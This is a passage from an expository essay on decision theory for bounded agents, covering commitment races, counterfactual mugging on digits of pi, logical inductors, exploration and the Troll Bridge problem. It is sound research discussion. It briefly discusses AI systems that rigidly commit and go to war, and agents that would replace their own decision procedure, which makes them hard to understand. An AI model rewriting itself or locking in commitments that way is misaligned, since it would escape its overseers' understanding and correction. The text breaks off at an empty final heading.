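In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first, after foreseeing how she will respond. She gets 0 if she keeps going and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor keeps going, and −10 if they crash. Alice resolves to keep going whatever happens, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve.

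Instead, the predictor keeps going. This makes Alice think of a kind of predictor she had overlooked, which Macé and colleagues call crazy because it keeps going no matter what she will do. If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores this discovery and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability p she would have given to a crazy predictor at the outset, had she thought of it as she should have. The policy of always keeping going would then have been worth −10p, and the policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. For instance, if she thinks she should have considered both kinds of predictor equally likely, always keeping going would have been worth −5, so she swerves.

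Alice is still updateless, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about which kind it is. If p is 1/20, she keeps going. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one, which hasn't swerved, must be crazy, and she crashes.

Being open-minded hurts Alice when p is above 1/10. An ordinary predictor can foresee that she will swerve if she thinks of a crazy predictor. It keeps going so that she'll think of one, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy according to its revised prior. They think following the best policy matters more.

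When a reader objected that the ability to revoke a commitment gives up value, Macé and colleagues replied that the agent loses no expected value according to the prior it now thinks it should have had. That answers the charge of irrationality, but an ordinary predictor would still have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. Two of the reasons they suggest are that being closed-minded may take less computation and that other players may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent with these reasons would want to become closed-minded early, which would put it back in a race to commit.

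In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) accepts that open-minded updateless choice could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that hadn't thought of some reasonable way to divide the money, provided the agent can follow such a policy when the time comes and can convince others that it will. But he thinks a more basic problem remains, because two updateless agents that both avoid responding to each other's demands are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each has a reason to keep going if it expects the other to swerve, and they needn't have the same expectations.

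### Whether sophisticated players would race

A common view is that sophisticated players would commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones often enough to make them unprofitable. With $10 to divide, a player who faces a demand for $9 could accept it slightly less than 5/9 of the time. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than an even split, so nobody would gain by racing to make it.

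DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Fair demands are less risky than unfair ones, because more kinds of agent will accept them. But he argues that the fair policy solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other player chooses a demand in response to it. Agents with different histories may not settle on the same way of bargaining. To avoid being exploited, the other player may also refuse to respond to anyone's policy, just as the fair player does.

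If the other player has already committed to demanding $9 without considering the fair player's policy, the fair player gets $1 about five times in nine, or 56 cents on average. Always giving in would get it $1, so the fair policy is worthwhile only if it deters enough of these demands.

Two players who want to be fair can also disagree about what fairness requires. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early on to punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could hope to get. When the systems meet, they go to war.

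These standards agree on an equal split of $10 if either player could keep the whole amount. Suppose instead that one player can keep at most $5. The Nash solution still gives each player $5, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $6.67 to the player without a cap and $3.33 to the other, so each gets two-thirds of their maximum. If each player commits to the standard that favours them, their demands total $11.67.

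Yudkowsky proposed a way to settle such disagreements. Each player starts with the outcome they consider fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for themselves and slightly worse for the other player, until they reach a bargain that both accept. They waste some money but avoid a fight, and neither gains by claiming a more selfish idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that a player who expects the other to back down may refuse to take part, because the procedure makes conflict less harmful and could encourage the other to demand more. The other player could promise not to demand more, but it is hard to verify a promise about what they would have demanded under different circumstances.

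Another proposal is to avoid thinking about the other player until after committing. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that this makes it easy for a superintelligent AI system to resist the other side's influence. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days, and now suggests only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster. In the ten-step example, a player who never looks at the other's choices can't be pressured by them, but two such players who both demand $9 still get nothing.

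Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that people find it hard to make binding commitments, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on preventing them.

### Commitments that depend on the other player's

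A player can also make a commitment conditional on what the other player commits to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and otherwise defects, so two copies of it cooperate. Two players dividing $10 could similarly each commit to an equal split if the other has made the same commitment.

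This works if both players want the same agreement, but a player who hopes for $6 would write a different program. The players could then race to choose their programs first. They also need a way to check each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require players to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

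Because checking takes time, commitments can clash even when they are visible. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict.

*Boomerang* proposes a compulsory waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. When the period ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this decision on what the others have already decided. In the ten-step example, two players who both committed at the first step would learn of the clash before it harmed them. They would still have to settle who withdraws, and if both waiting periods ended at the same moment, they would be playing Chicken again.

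A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how players bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the players could agree to make the same demands as before but receive 50 cents each if the demands clash. DiGiovanni argues that such agreements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the players to agree on what is fair.

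This works only if the players keep their demands the same. If they could change them at the tenth step of the race, committing would be worth $9 × (1 − q) + $0.50 × q, and the probability that each player commits would rise from 80% to 89%. Each player's expected payoff would fall from $1.80 to $1.44 because clashes, though less costly, would happen more often.

Players in a race may also lock in commitments that rule out such an agreement. Finding one can take a lot of computation, and players who commit at the first step have no time for it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study how hard it is to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists when players can make various kinds of commitment. They give efficient algorithms for some cases but show that others are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves them quickly in general.

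## Bets on mathematical facts the agent has not yet computed

Players in a commitment race want to commit before they learn what someone else has decided. An agent with no rival can similarly want to commit to a bet on a mathematical fact before computing it, because a bet that looks good before the calculation can look pointless afterward. This problem grew out of a puzzle about an ordinary coin.

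### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet the predictor again.

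Paying brings the agent nothing in return. But before the toss, the expected gain from being an agent that pays was

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while an agent that refuses gets $0 either way. Nesov notes that an agent with advance notice could have signed a contract that cost it $1,000 if it refused. Without notice, nothing can make it pay except its own way of reaching decisions.

One reader offered a more realistic version. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and he asks you to repay him. Most people probably would, but other readers pointed out that repaying him also keeps a friendship going, and that he would have handed over the winnings without first checking whether you would repay a loss. Nesov's problem involves no friendship, and the predictor checks whether you would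 pay before it gives you anything.

Another reader imagined a second predictor, which gives $10,000 only to agents that would refuse the first one. If an agent is sure to meet one of the two, being an agent that pays is better if the chance of meeting the second is below about 33%. The answer therefore depends on the agent's prior, but few people would put the chance that high, so the example doesn't show that paying is a mistake.

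More computing power does not change this, because the agent learns how the coin landed from the predictor, not by calculation.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

LessWrong readers were already debating a mathematical version of counterfactual mugging when Nesov turned one of his replies into a post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, on 5 September 2009. The post seems to be the first full statement of the problem. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay when the digit is even.

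A reasoner with unlimited computation knows from the start that the digit is 8, so it gives "the digit is odd" probability 0 and always sees paying as a loss of $100. A limited reasoner that hasn't computed the digit gives it a 1/2 chance of being odd and values the policy of paying at $4,950. Later it computes the digit and learns that the profitable branch was never possible. Its two judgements conflict only because it couldn't compute the digit at the start, so removing the agent's limit removes the problem. Making the predictor equally limited wouldn't help, since the conflict is between two stages of the same agent's reasoning.

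Nesov argues that the agent cannot win both ways by computing the digit first and paying only if it is odd. Nesov uses the next digit, which is 5, as an example. The program "pay if the digit is odd" would pay, so a predictor that merely ran it would hand over the $10,000. But this agent would refuse whenever the predictor actually asked for money. Nesov's predictor therefore replaces the part of the program that computes the digit's parity with the answer "even". The edited program refuses, and the agent gets nothing.

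### Whether to pay

Nesov argues that the agent should pay because the digit is no different from the coin. He asks us to assume that the coin is deterministic, so it was always going to land tails, just as the digit of pi was always going to be even. Heads and an odd digit seemed possible only because the agent didn't know enough. This is his reply to the objection that a coin, unlike a digit of pi, could have turned out differently. The resemblance is even closer if the predictor picks at random which digit to ask about.

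The usual argument about character also applies. An agent that would refuse to pay has to expect the predictor to tell it, in half the cases it can foresee, that it has just missed $10,000. If it wants to be the kind of agent that pays, it has to pay when the predictor asks.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a 2012 post, compares the request, once the agent has done the calculation, to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. The argument against paying starts from how strange it seems to keep accepting bargains for the benefit of worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5.

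A reader also questioned whether the problem makes sense, telling Nesov that no objective fact settles what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even, because the agent's program is fixed and the digit is odd. Any answer, the reader argued, depends on how the predictor edits the program. The reader asked whether the predictor could also work out what the agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a remote digit comes from a single procedure, which the predictor can find and change, while the oddness of 1 is involved in almost everything the agent knows. He thought that making 1 even would therefore be a much harder edit, but not a different kind of edit.

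The same reader then found a reason to pay that doesn't depend on a digit of pi having been different. An agent that computes "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or whether the agent itself is the edited copy inside the predictor's test. If it is the copy, paying earns $10,000 for the original agent. This resembles Neal's argument for one-boxing.

Readers of the 2012 post suggested comparing proofs instead of editing programs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because the digit is not even. The predictor could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. A proof based on how the agent behaves might take a few lines, whereas one that relies on the digit being odd has to compute the digit. But if someone found a very quick way to compute it, the second kind of proof could be shorter, and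 an agent willing to pay would lose its reward.

A more practical objection is that the predictor may know pi in advance. It could then ask only about even digits and collect $100 every time. Nesov stipulates that the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. One reader of the 2012 post wanted to verify this, for example by checking that the predictor had tossed a coin to decide whether to reward odd or even digits. With that assurance, he would pay even if the digit was as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. I find this the most convincing of the objections, but it is a reason to distrust some predictors, and an agent that trusts the predictor still has to decide whether to pay.

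### Garrabrant's hidden bit

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives an exact version that avoids the question of what would follow from a false statement about pi. The agent and the predictor each have their own logical inductor and play a long series of rounds.

In round n there is a bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The axioms of arithmetic don't settle its value, so neither party can deduce it. The agent's inductor receives the bit by round n. The predictor's inductor, Qₙ, receives it only much later, so at the time of the prediction it still gives each value a probability of 1/2. In every other respect the predictor is far more powerful, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if it received a 0 or a 1. The agent's action Aₙ is to take 5 or 10, and its utility is

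Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

The agent always gets the amount it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to 100 more, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0. Dividing by 1,000 only keeps the utility between 0 and 1. Leaving that out, the four possible policies give these payoffs:

| Agent's policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
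|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 in both cases | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 in both cases | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if the bit is 0, and 10 if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take 10 if the bit is 0, and 5 if it is 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The third policy is the best, but the agent learns the first. It occasionally tries each action at random, so it has a record of what both of them pay:

1. In rounds where the bit is 0, the second term of the formula is zero. Taking 10 pays 10 and taking 5 pays 5, so the agent learns to take 10.
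2. In rounds where the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a 0. Its actual choice doesn't affect this, so taking 10 again pays 5 more than taking 5, and the agent learns to take 10.
3. The predictor foresees that the agent would take 10 if the bit were 0. The bonus therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and the agent averages about 10 instead of 57.5.

The agent makes no wrong estimates in this derivation. When the bit is 1, it would like to have been an agent that takes 5 when the bit is 0, but it is too late to become one. When the bit is 0, it could take 5, but it has no reason to care about the prediction.

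The agent would do better without the bit. If it had to choose before receiving the bit, it could expect 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 from taking 5, and 10 from taking 10. The predictor can foresee even the agent's random trials, so trying 5 would earn the bonus and trying 10 would forfeit it. The agent would therefore learn to take 5. (Garrabrant's post has "10" here, which must be a slip, since his reasoning leads to 5.) As in agent-simulates-predictor, the agent does worse because it knows something that it can't avoid acting on.

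Giving the predictor the bit at the same time wouldn't fix the problem. If the bit were 1 and the predictor knew it, the formula would require a probability conditional on the bit being 0, which the predictor would consider impossible.

Garrabrant admits that the set-up may look contrived but says that the same thing happens all the time, for example when people keep secrets. If someone refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide, their refusal reveals that they are hiding something. To protect future secrets, they also have to be evasive when they have nothing to hide, which may annoy people for no immediate benefit. Having nothing to hide corresponds to a bit of 0, and being evasive anyway corresponds to taking 5.

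He also says that poker is all about this. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, everyone else folds. If the player sometimes bets heavily with weak hands too, those bets may lose money, but opponents can no longer be sure whether a heavy bet means a strong hand, so they will call when the hand is strong.

### Wanting to bind oneself

Before the bit arrives, Garrabrant's agent can foresee that it will take 10 in either case and average 10. If it could bind itself to take 5 in both cases, it would average 55, so it has a reason to replace its decision procedure. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability and considers it a bad sign for any decision theory, even if it happens only in theory. Such a change also makes the agent hard to understand, because studying the original procedure may reveal little about what the agent will do after replacing it.

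The digit of pi leads to the same conflict. Suppose an agent too weak to compute the digit has to write a more powerful program that will face the predictor in its place. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked. Making it pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on unknown digits would accept, so it writes a program that pays even when the digit is obvious to the program.

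Slepnev (2013), in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, writes that a weak agent should apparently pay, while a strong agent should apparently refuse, because the digit is as obvious to it as 1 = 1. But the weak agent would not want to create a strong agent that refuses.

People disagree about how much this matters. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought it a waste of time to study theories that an agent would want to abandon, since an AI system wouldn't keep them for long. Demski replied that theories an agent would want to keep may be impossible. If reflective consistency can't be combined with logical uncertainty, people may have to give it up and find another way to get what they wanted from it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties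 over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Why a logical inductor has no clear prior to return to

An ordinary Bayesian agent can solve the hidden-bit problem by choosing updatelessly. Its beliefs at any time are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so it can go back to the prior and choose the policy that averages 57.5.

Garrabrant says that nobody knows how to do this with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's early market prices aren't a fixed prior from which the later ones follow by conditioning. The early prices may be wrong about many things, including how the predictor works. The agent could go back to them, but it would lose much of its sound reasoning along with its knowledge of the bit.

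*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raised a related question in July 2009, before Nesov's version with pi. The predictor's offer depends on whether a marble in an urn is red or blue, and the agent stands to gain or lose the same amount. The agent has studied the marble for years, and its estimate has gone up and down. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of the favourable colour was above 50%, so the question is which of its estimates the agent should use. For a fair coin, the obvious choice is the estimate from before the toss, when everyone agrees on the odds, but a mathematical statement has no comparable moment.

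Slepnev and others at the 2013 workshop tried to construct a "logical prior" that an agent could inherit from its less powerful creators. An agent with this prior should pay when the predictor asks about a digit of pi, but if someone offers it a simple bet on the digit, it should compute the digit first and bet on the right answer. Refusing to calculate would meet only the first requirement.

In their first attempt, they built up a mathematical theory by adding axioms one at a time, choosing at random between each axiom and its negation and checking only for contradictions with short proofs. They wanted to give some weight to theories that are inconsistent in ways the creators couldn't have noticed. But the process can get stuck at an axiom where both choices lead to a short contradiction.

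A later, more successful attempt starts with several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these must be inconsistent. The agent samples valid proofs from all the theories, with a probability that depends on proof length, and uses the sample to estimate what it would gain by running each possible program. It then runs the one with the highest estimate. Because the agent chooses a program instead of an action, it can choose one that computes the digit before making a simple bet. Slepnev reports that this handles both demands "given a suitable prior". The agent still needs to know which theories to include and how to weight them.

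### Two types of updatelessness

Demski argues that there are two kinds of updatelessness. In agent-simulates-predictor, an agent that ignores its knowledge of the prediction is better off in the situation where it chooses. He calls this all-upside updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays is worse off, and the benefit goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes is real. He calls this mixed-upside updatelessness, because whether the trade is good depends entirely on the prior.

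A commenter replied that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that has seen tails exists whether or not it pays. In agent-simulates-predictor, an agent that computes "two-boxing" and then one-boxes would make its own situation impossible, because the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing. Demski agreed and restated his distinction as one between policies that rule out a possible situation in a way that is certainly an improvement and policies that gamble one possibility against another.

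An agent can recognise an all-upside policy without settling on exact odds, but it needs odds to evaluate a mixed-upside policy. For a mathematical statement, these odds change with each step of reasoning. Demski's example is a bet on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, where it isn't clear how many facts about primes the agent should take into account.

Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if a certain 100-digit number is composite, and would have given $10,000 if it were prime. Paying is then a good policy if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 101.

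| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the number | About 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it | About 1 in 61 | $65 |
| The result of a full test, which finds it composite | 0 | −$100 |

The agent should first refuse, then pay, then refuse again. Demski wants it to be updateless enough to accept a good gamble, but not so updateless that it forgets the structure of the problem and acts at random. He sees no obvious point at which it becomes too updateless.

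Another commenter tried to avoid probabilities by using a proof-searching agent. The agent searches only short proofs, while the predictor can use medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent in full. Finding the digit takes a long proof. The predictor gives the reward if the digit is odd and the predictor can prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The agent adds up its payoffs for the even and odd cases and chooses the action with the highest total it can prove.

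The agent can easily prove that paying yields a total of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. Refusing could yield more only if the predictor also rewarded an agent that refuses, which would require a medium-length proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". Simulating the agent would give another medium-length proof showing that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit isn't even. The set-up assumes that no proof of that length can settle the digit, so refusing can't earn the reward and the agent pays.

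The commenter wasn't satisfied with this result, because the agent doesn't know that the digit is hard to compute. The commenter argued that an agent too weak to compute the digit is also too weak to prove that computing it takes a long time. As far as the agent can prove, the digit might take only a few steps to compute, in which case the predictor might reward every agent. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

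Demski answered that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof, since it could guess from experience that a digit is hard to compute. The commenter accepted that this might work, and suggested that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program to run in its place. Demski worried that an inductor's beliefs are so poor at that stage that it might choose a terrible program.

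## Learning what an untaken action would have done

Garrabrant's hidden-bit agent learned the payoffs of taking 5 and taking 10 because it sometimes tried each at random. An agent with limited computation often can't prove what an action's payoff will be, so it has to estimate it from experience. If it never takes the action, a wrong estimate can last forever, because no experience corrects it.

### The five-and-ten problem for a market

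The choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, which a proof-searching agent got wrong because of Löb's theorem, also causes trouble for an agent that learns. In Garrabrant's version, the agent faces the choice repeatedly, and its utility each time is a tenth of the amount it takes, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking $5 and conditional on taking $10. It takes $5 if the first estimate is higher and $10 otherwise.

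One would expect this agent to settle on 10. But with some logical inductors it settles on 5, for example if a single trader starts out with most of the money in the market. This trader uses conditional contracts, which take effect only if a stated condition holds. If it doesn't hold, the market cancels the contract and both sides get their money back. In every round:

1. The trader uses contracts conditional on the agent taking 5 to hold the market's estimate for 5 at about 0.5, which is correct.
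2. It sells contracts conditional on the agent taking 10 until the estimate for 10 is close to 0. They are really worth 1, so the trader would lose almost 1 on each contract if the agent took 10.
3. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
4. The market cancels the second set of contracts. The first set had accurate prices, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round.

A poorer trader with an accurate estimate can buy the underpriced contracts, but not enough to move the price. It gets its money back every time, so it never becomes rich enough to correct the market. The inductor still meets its own standard, because no trader can make unlimited profits from contracts that are always refunded. As with a spurious proof, the low estimate for 10 is never corrected because the agent acts on it.

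A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders that bet on every action having at least some small probability, so that the rich trader would eventually lose its money. Sam Eisenstat replied that the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10, not if the market merely expects that it might. He also defended using such an artificial trader, saying that a logical inductor's exact behavior is hard to work out, so people often have to consider the worst case.

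### Whether the approximation is at fault

Another commenter pointed out that agents with a halting oracle don't need a special rule to get this problem right, because they can prove what taking 10 pays without ever having taken it. The commenter concluded that the difficulty seems to come from the approximation (the logical inductor) and not from the ideal reasoner it approximates.

Eisenstat agreed that ideas about provability can fix this example. If the inductor is certain of everything it has already proved and its prices obey the basic rules of logic, the agent takes 10, since the payoffs are easy to prove. But he said the example was only an illustration, and that logical inductors are meant for decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions would yield and must generalise from experience. He would have liked to carry over more ideas from agents with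 oracles, but thought learning was a different kind of problem and would need new ideas.

The essay *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) disputes Garrabrant's construction even for an ordinary logical inductor. The market limits traders to bets they can afford to lose, but a trader that buys a statement after someone has proved it can't lose, so the limit doesn't apply. If a proof appears that taking 10 pays 10, a small trader can place an enormous bet on it and overwhelm the rich trader. The essay conjectures that the order in which proofs arrive could lead any logical inductor to either choice. The argument applies only if a proof arrives, so it doesn't cover the decisions Eisenstat had in mind.

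An idealised agent can also avoid getting stuck on 5 without using proofs. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) observes that an agent that always takes 5 is very unstable, because its estimate for 10 becomes exactly right as soon as it gives taking 10 any probability. The essay uses this to design an agent that consults a special oracle and always takes 10. A tiny probability helps a learner much less, because a learner that takes 10 once in a million rounds waits about a million rounds for each observation.

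### Random exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action now and then. The market that Garrabrant and colleagues designed also prices statements about the agent's own decision, so the agent can use these prices to decide when to explore. It picks a small number ε and follows these rules:

- If the market's probability that it takes 5 is below ε, it takes 5.
- If the market's probability that it takes 10 is below ε, it takes 10.
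- Otherwise, it takes whichever has the higher expected utility.

Suppose ε is 1/100 and the agent usually takes 5. If the market's probability for 10 fell below 1/100, the agent would certainly take 10. Traders could profit by betting on this, which would push the probability back up. The probability therefore stays close to 1/100, and the agent takes 10 in about one round in a hundred, in rounds the market cannot predict. In each of them, the rich trader has to honour contracts it sold for almost nothing. It eventually runs out of money, the estimate for 10 rises to 1, and the agent settles on 10. After that, it takes 5 in at most 1% of rounds.

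Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent must not be able to predict its own exploration. If it knew when it was about to explore, it could treat those rounds as a separate case and not apply what it learned to other rounds. It might conclude that taking 10 is good when exploring and bad otherwise. If it then never took 10 outside exploration, it would not discover its mistake.

The obvious drawback is that the agent keeps taking actions it has good reason to think are bad. Garrabrant notes that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If ε is 1/1,000, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could take about ten such actions daily.

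### How exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Garrabrant considers another problem with exploration more serious. An agent can take an action either by choosing it or by exploring, and the consequences may differ. In particular, someone who can predict the agent's choices may be unable to predict its exploration.

His example is close to Newcomb's problem. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes 5. The agent's utility is

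U = (A + 100 × p) / 1000,

where A is the amount it takes. Leaving out the division by 1,000, the agent gets 10 for taking 10, or 5 for taking 5, plus a bonus of up to 100 for being expected to take 5. The predictor is the same market that the agent consults, so the two are equally powerful.

With ε at 1/100, p is about 0.99 if the agent usually takes 5, and about 0.01 if it usually takes 10. The market can't tell when the agent will explore, so p is the same in rounds where it explores as in rounds where it doesn't. The payoffs are therefore:

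| The agent's habit | Payoff in a round where it takes 5 | Payoff in a round where it takes 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes 5 | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 | About 104 |
| Usually takes 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 | About 11 |

An agent that usually takes 5 learns through exploration that taking 10 pays 5 more. As it takes 10 more often, p falls and the bonus shrinks, but taking 10 still pays 5 more than taking 5 at any given value of p. The agent ends up taking 10 almost every time and averages about 11, when it could have averaged about 104.

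All of the agent's observations are accurate, and the rich trader plays no part. Exploration makes the agent's action independent of the prediction, so the agent learns that the two are independent. It needs to know how the prediction would respond to a change of habit, and it can't learn that from single surprising actions.

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both players start out cooperating and get 3 each. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 4 and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves both with 1, but the agent sees no connection between its choice and the opponent's.

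Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example. Someone applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores at random. The interviewer judges character very well, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. An applicant who would steal as a matter of policy doesn't get hired. But the interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly, so a guard who tries stealing once finds it profitable.

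A predictor strong enough to foresee exploration helps, but giving both sides equal power doesn't, since they already have it. The stronger predictor would also help in the hidden-bit problem if the agent had to choose before receiving the bit. Exploration that others can predict would have a similar effect, but Demski and Garrabrant's reason for keeping it unpredictable to the agent itself would still apply.

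### Troll Bridge

Exploration gives the agent correct information about the better action in the five-and-ten problem, but in Troll Bridge it destroys what the agent is trying to learn about. The essay *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Eisenstat. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives a version for agents that use logical inductors. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, and a troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it is exploring.

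| What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Stays | 5 |
| Crosses because crossing looks best | 10 |
| Crosses because it is exploring | 0 |

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous crosses only when it explores. The bridge then blows up every time, which seems to confirm the belief. This bad outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs. A simple learner that only tracks its rewards can do well if it starts out optimistic, because it will cross regularly and nearly always get 10.

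An agent that also reasons about its own program seems bound to stop crossing, however optimistic it was at first. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses in this round, it gets 0". The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has found a proof of C by the time it decides.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. Either crossing looked best or the agent was exploring.
3. Since the agent has proved C, it expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so crossing didn't look best.
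4. The agent was therefore exploring. The troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got 0.
5. So if the agent has a proof of C, C is true. The agent knows its own program and the troll's rule, so it can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove C. Once it does, it crosses only when exploring.

The agent might have crossed safely for a very long time, collecting 10 in almost every round, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof. Giving it less time to think only delays this, provided the time keeps growing from round to round.

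Demski presents this as a sketch and says he hasn't checked it in detail. The third step requires the market's prices to agree closely enough with what the agent has proved. The sketch assumes that they do in all sufficiently late rounds, and that the agent can tell when a round is late enough. Löb's theorem also has to work with a deadline, since the proof must be found before the agent decides. *Troll Bridge* repeats the conclusion for agents with logical inductors but leaves out the proof.

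Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, didn't believe the argument when he first read it. He suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market becomes certain of a statement as soon as someone proves it, a proof of C would immediately ruin this trader. He would have been surprised if a market that responded to proofs a little more slowly behaved differently, but he accepted that the delay might block the argument.

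### Troll Bridge without limits

We can test whether limited computation causes the problem by giving the agent unlimited computation. *Troll Bridge* includes a version in which the agent's probabilities respect every logical consequence of its axioms. The agent uses a form of the diagonal step instead of exploring, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only in that case. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

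Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, and it crosses. Staying pays more, so the agent must have crossed because of the diagonal step. The troll therefore blew up the bridge, and crossing did pay −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing pays −10, so it stays.

The agent refuses because it is certain that it would be blown up, not because it is cautious. It would refuse even if being blown up meant losing only 0.000001, whereas an agent that weighed the risks should accept a small chance of that loss for a good chance of gaining 10. So the problem remains without the resource bound, and self-reference is the more likely cause. If anything, the bound protects a limited agent as long as it hasn't found the proof.

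One commenter said that the reasoning against crossing sounds sane in an earlier version of the problem, where the agent acts only on proofs and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea. That would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it is better not to cross. The respondent agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological but doubted that it is sane. People considering a chess move have to work out what it leads to without first assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise, they might avoid a good move just because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because they always avoid it. The agent also reasons as if its decision to cross could make arithmetic inconsistent.

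I find the reply more convincing for the agent that uses probabilities. An agent that acts only on proofs understandably stays off the bridge, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the lack of a proof doesn't justify staying off for an agent that can act on probabilities.

Changing how the agent explores does not easily avoid the difficulty. A slightly broader form of the diagonal step makes the agent take any action it gives a probability below ε, and random exploration does much the same using an outside source of chance. All of these rules prevent the agent from dismissing an action only because it never takes it, and the troll can punish any of them. *Troll Bridge* considers giving up such rules, but spurious proofs would then return, and they are much more common than trolls. It also allows that the problem may be too hard, in which case we have to accept that agents will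 be vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

### A market that lets the agent cross

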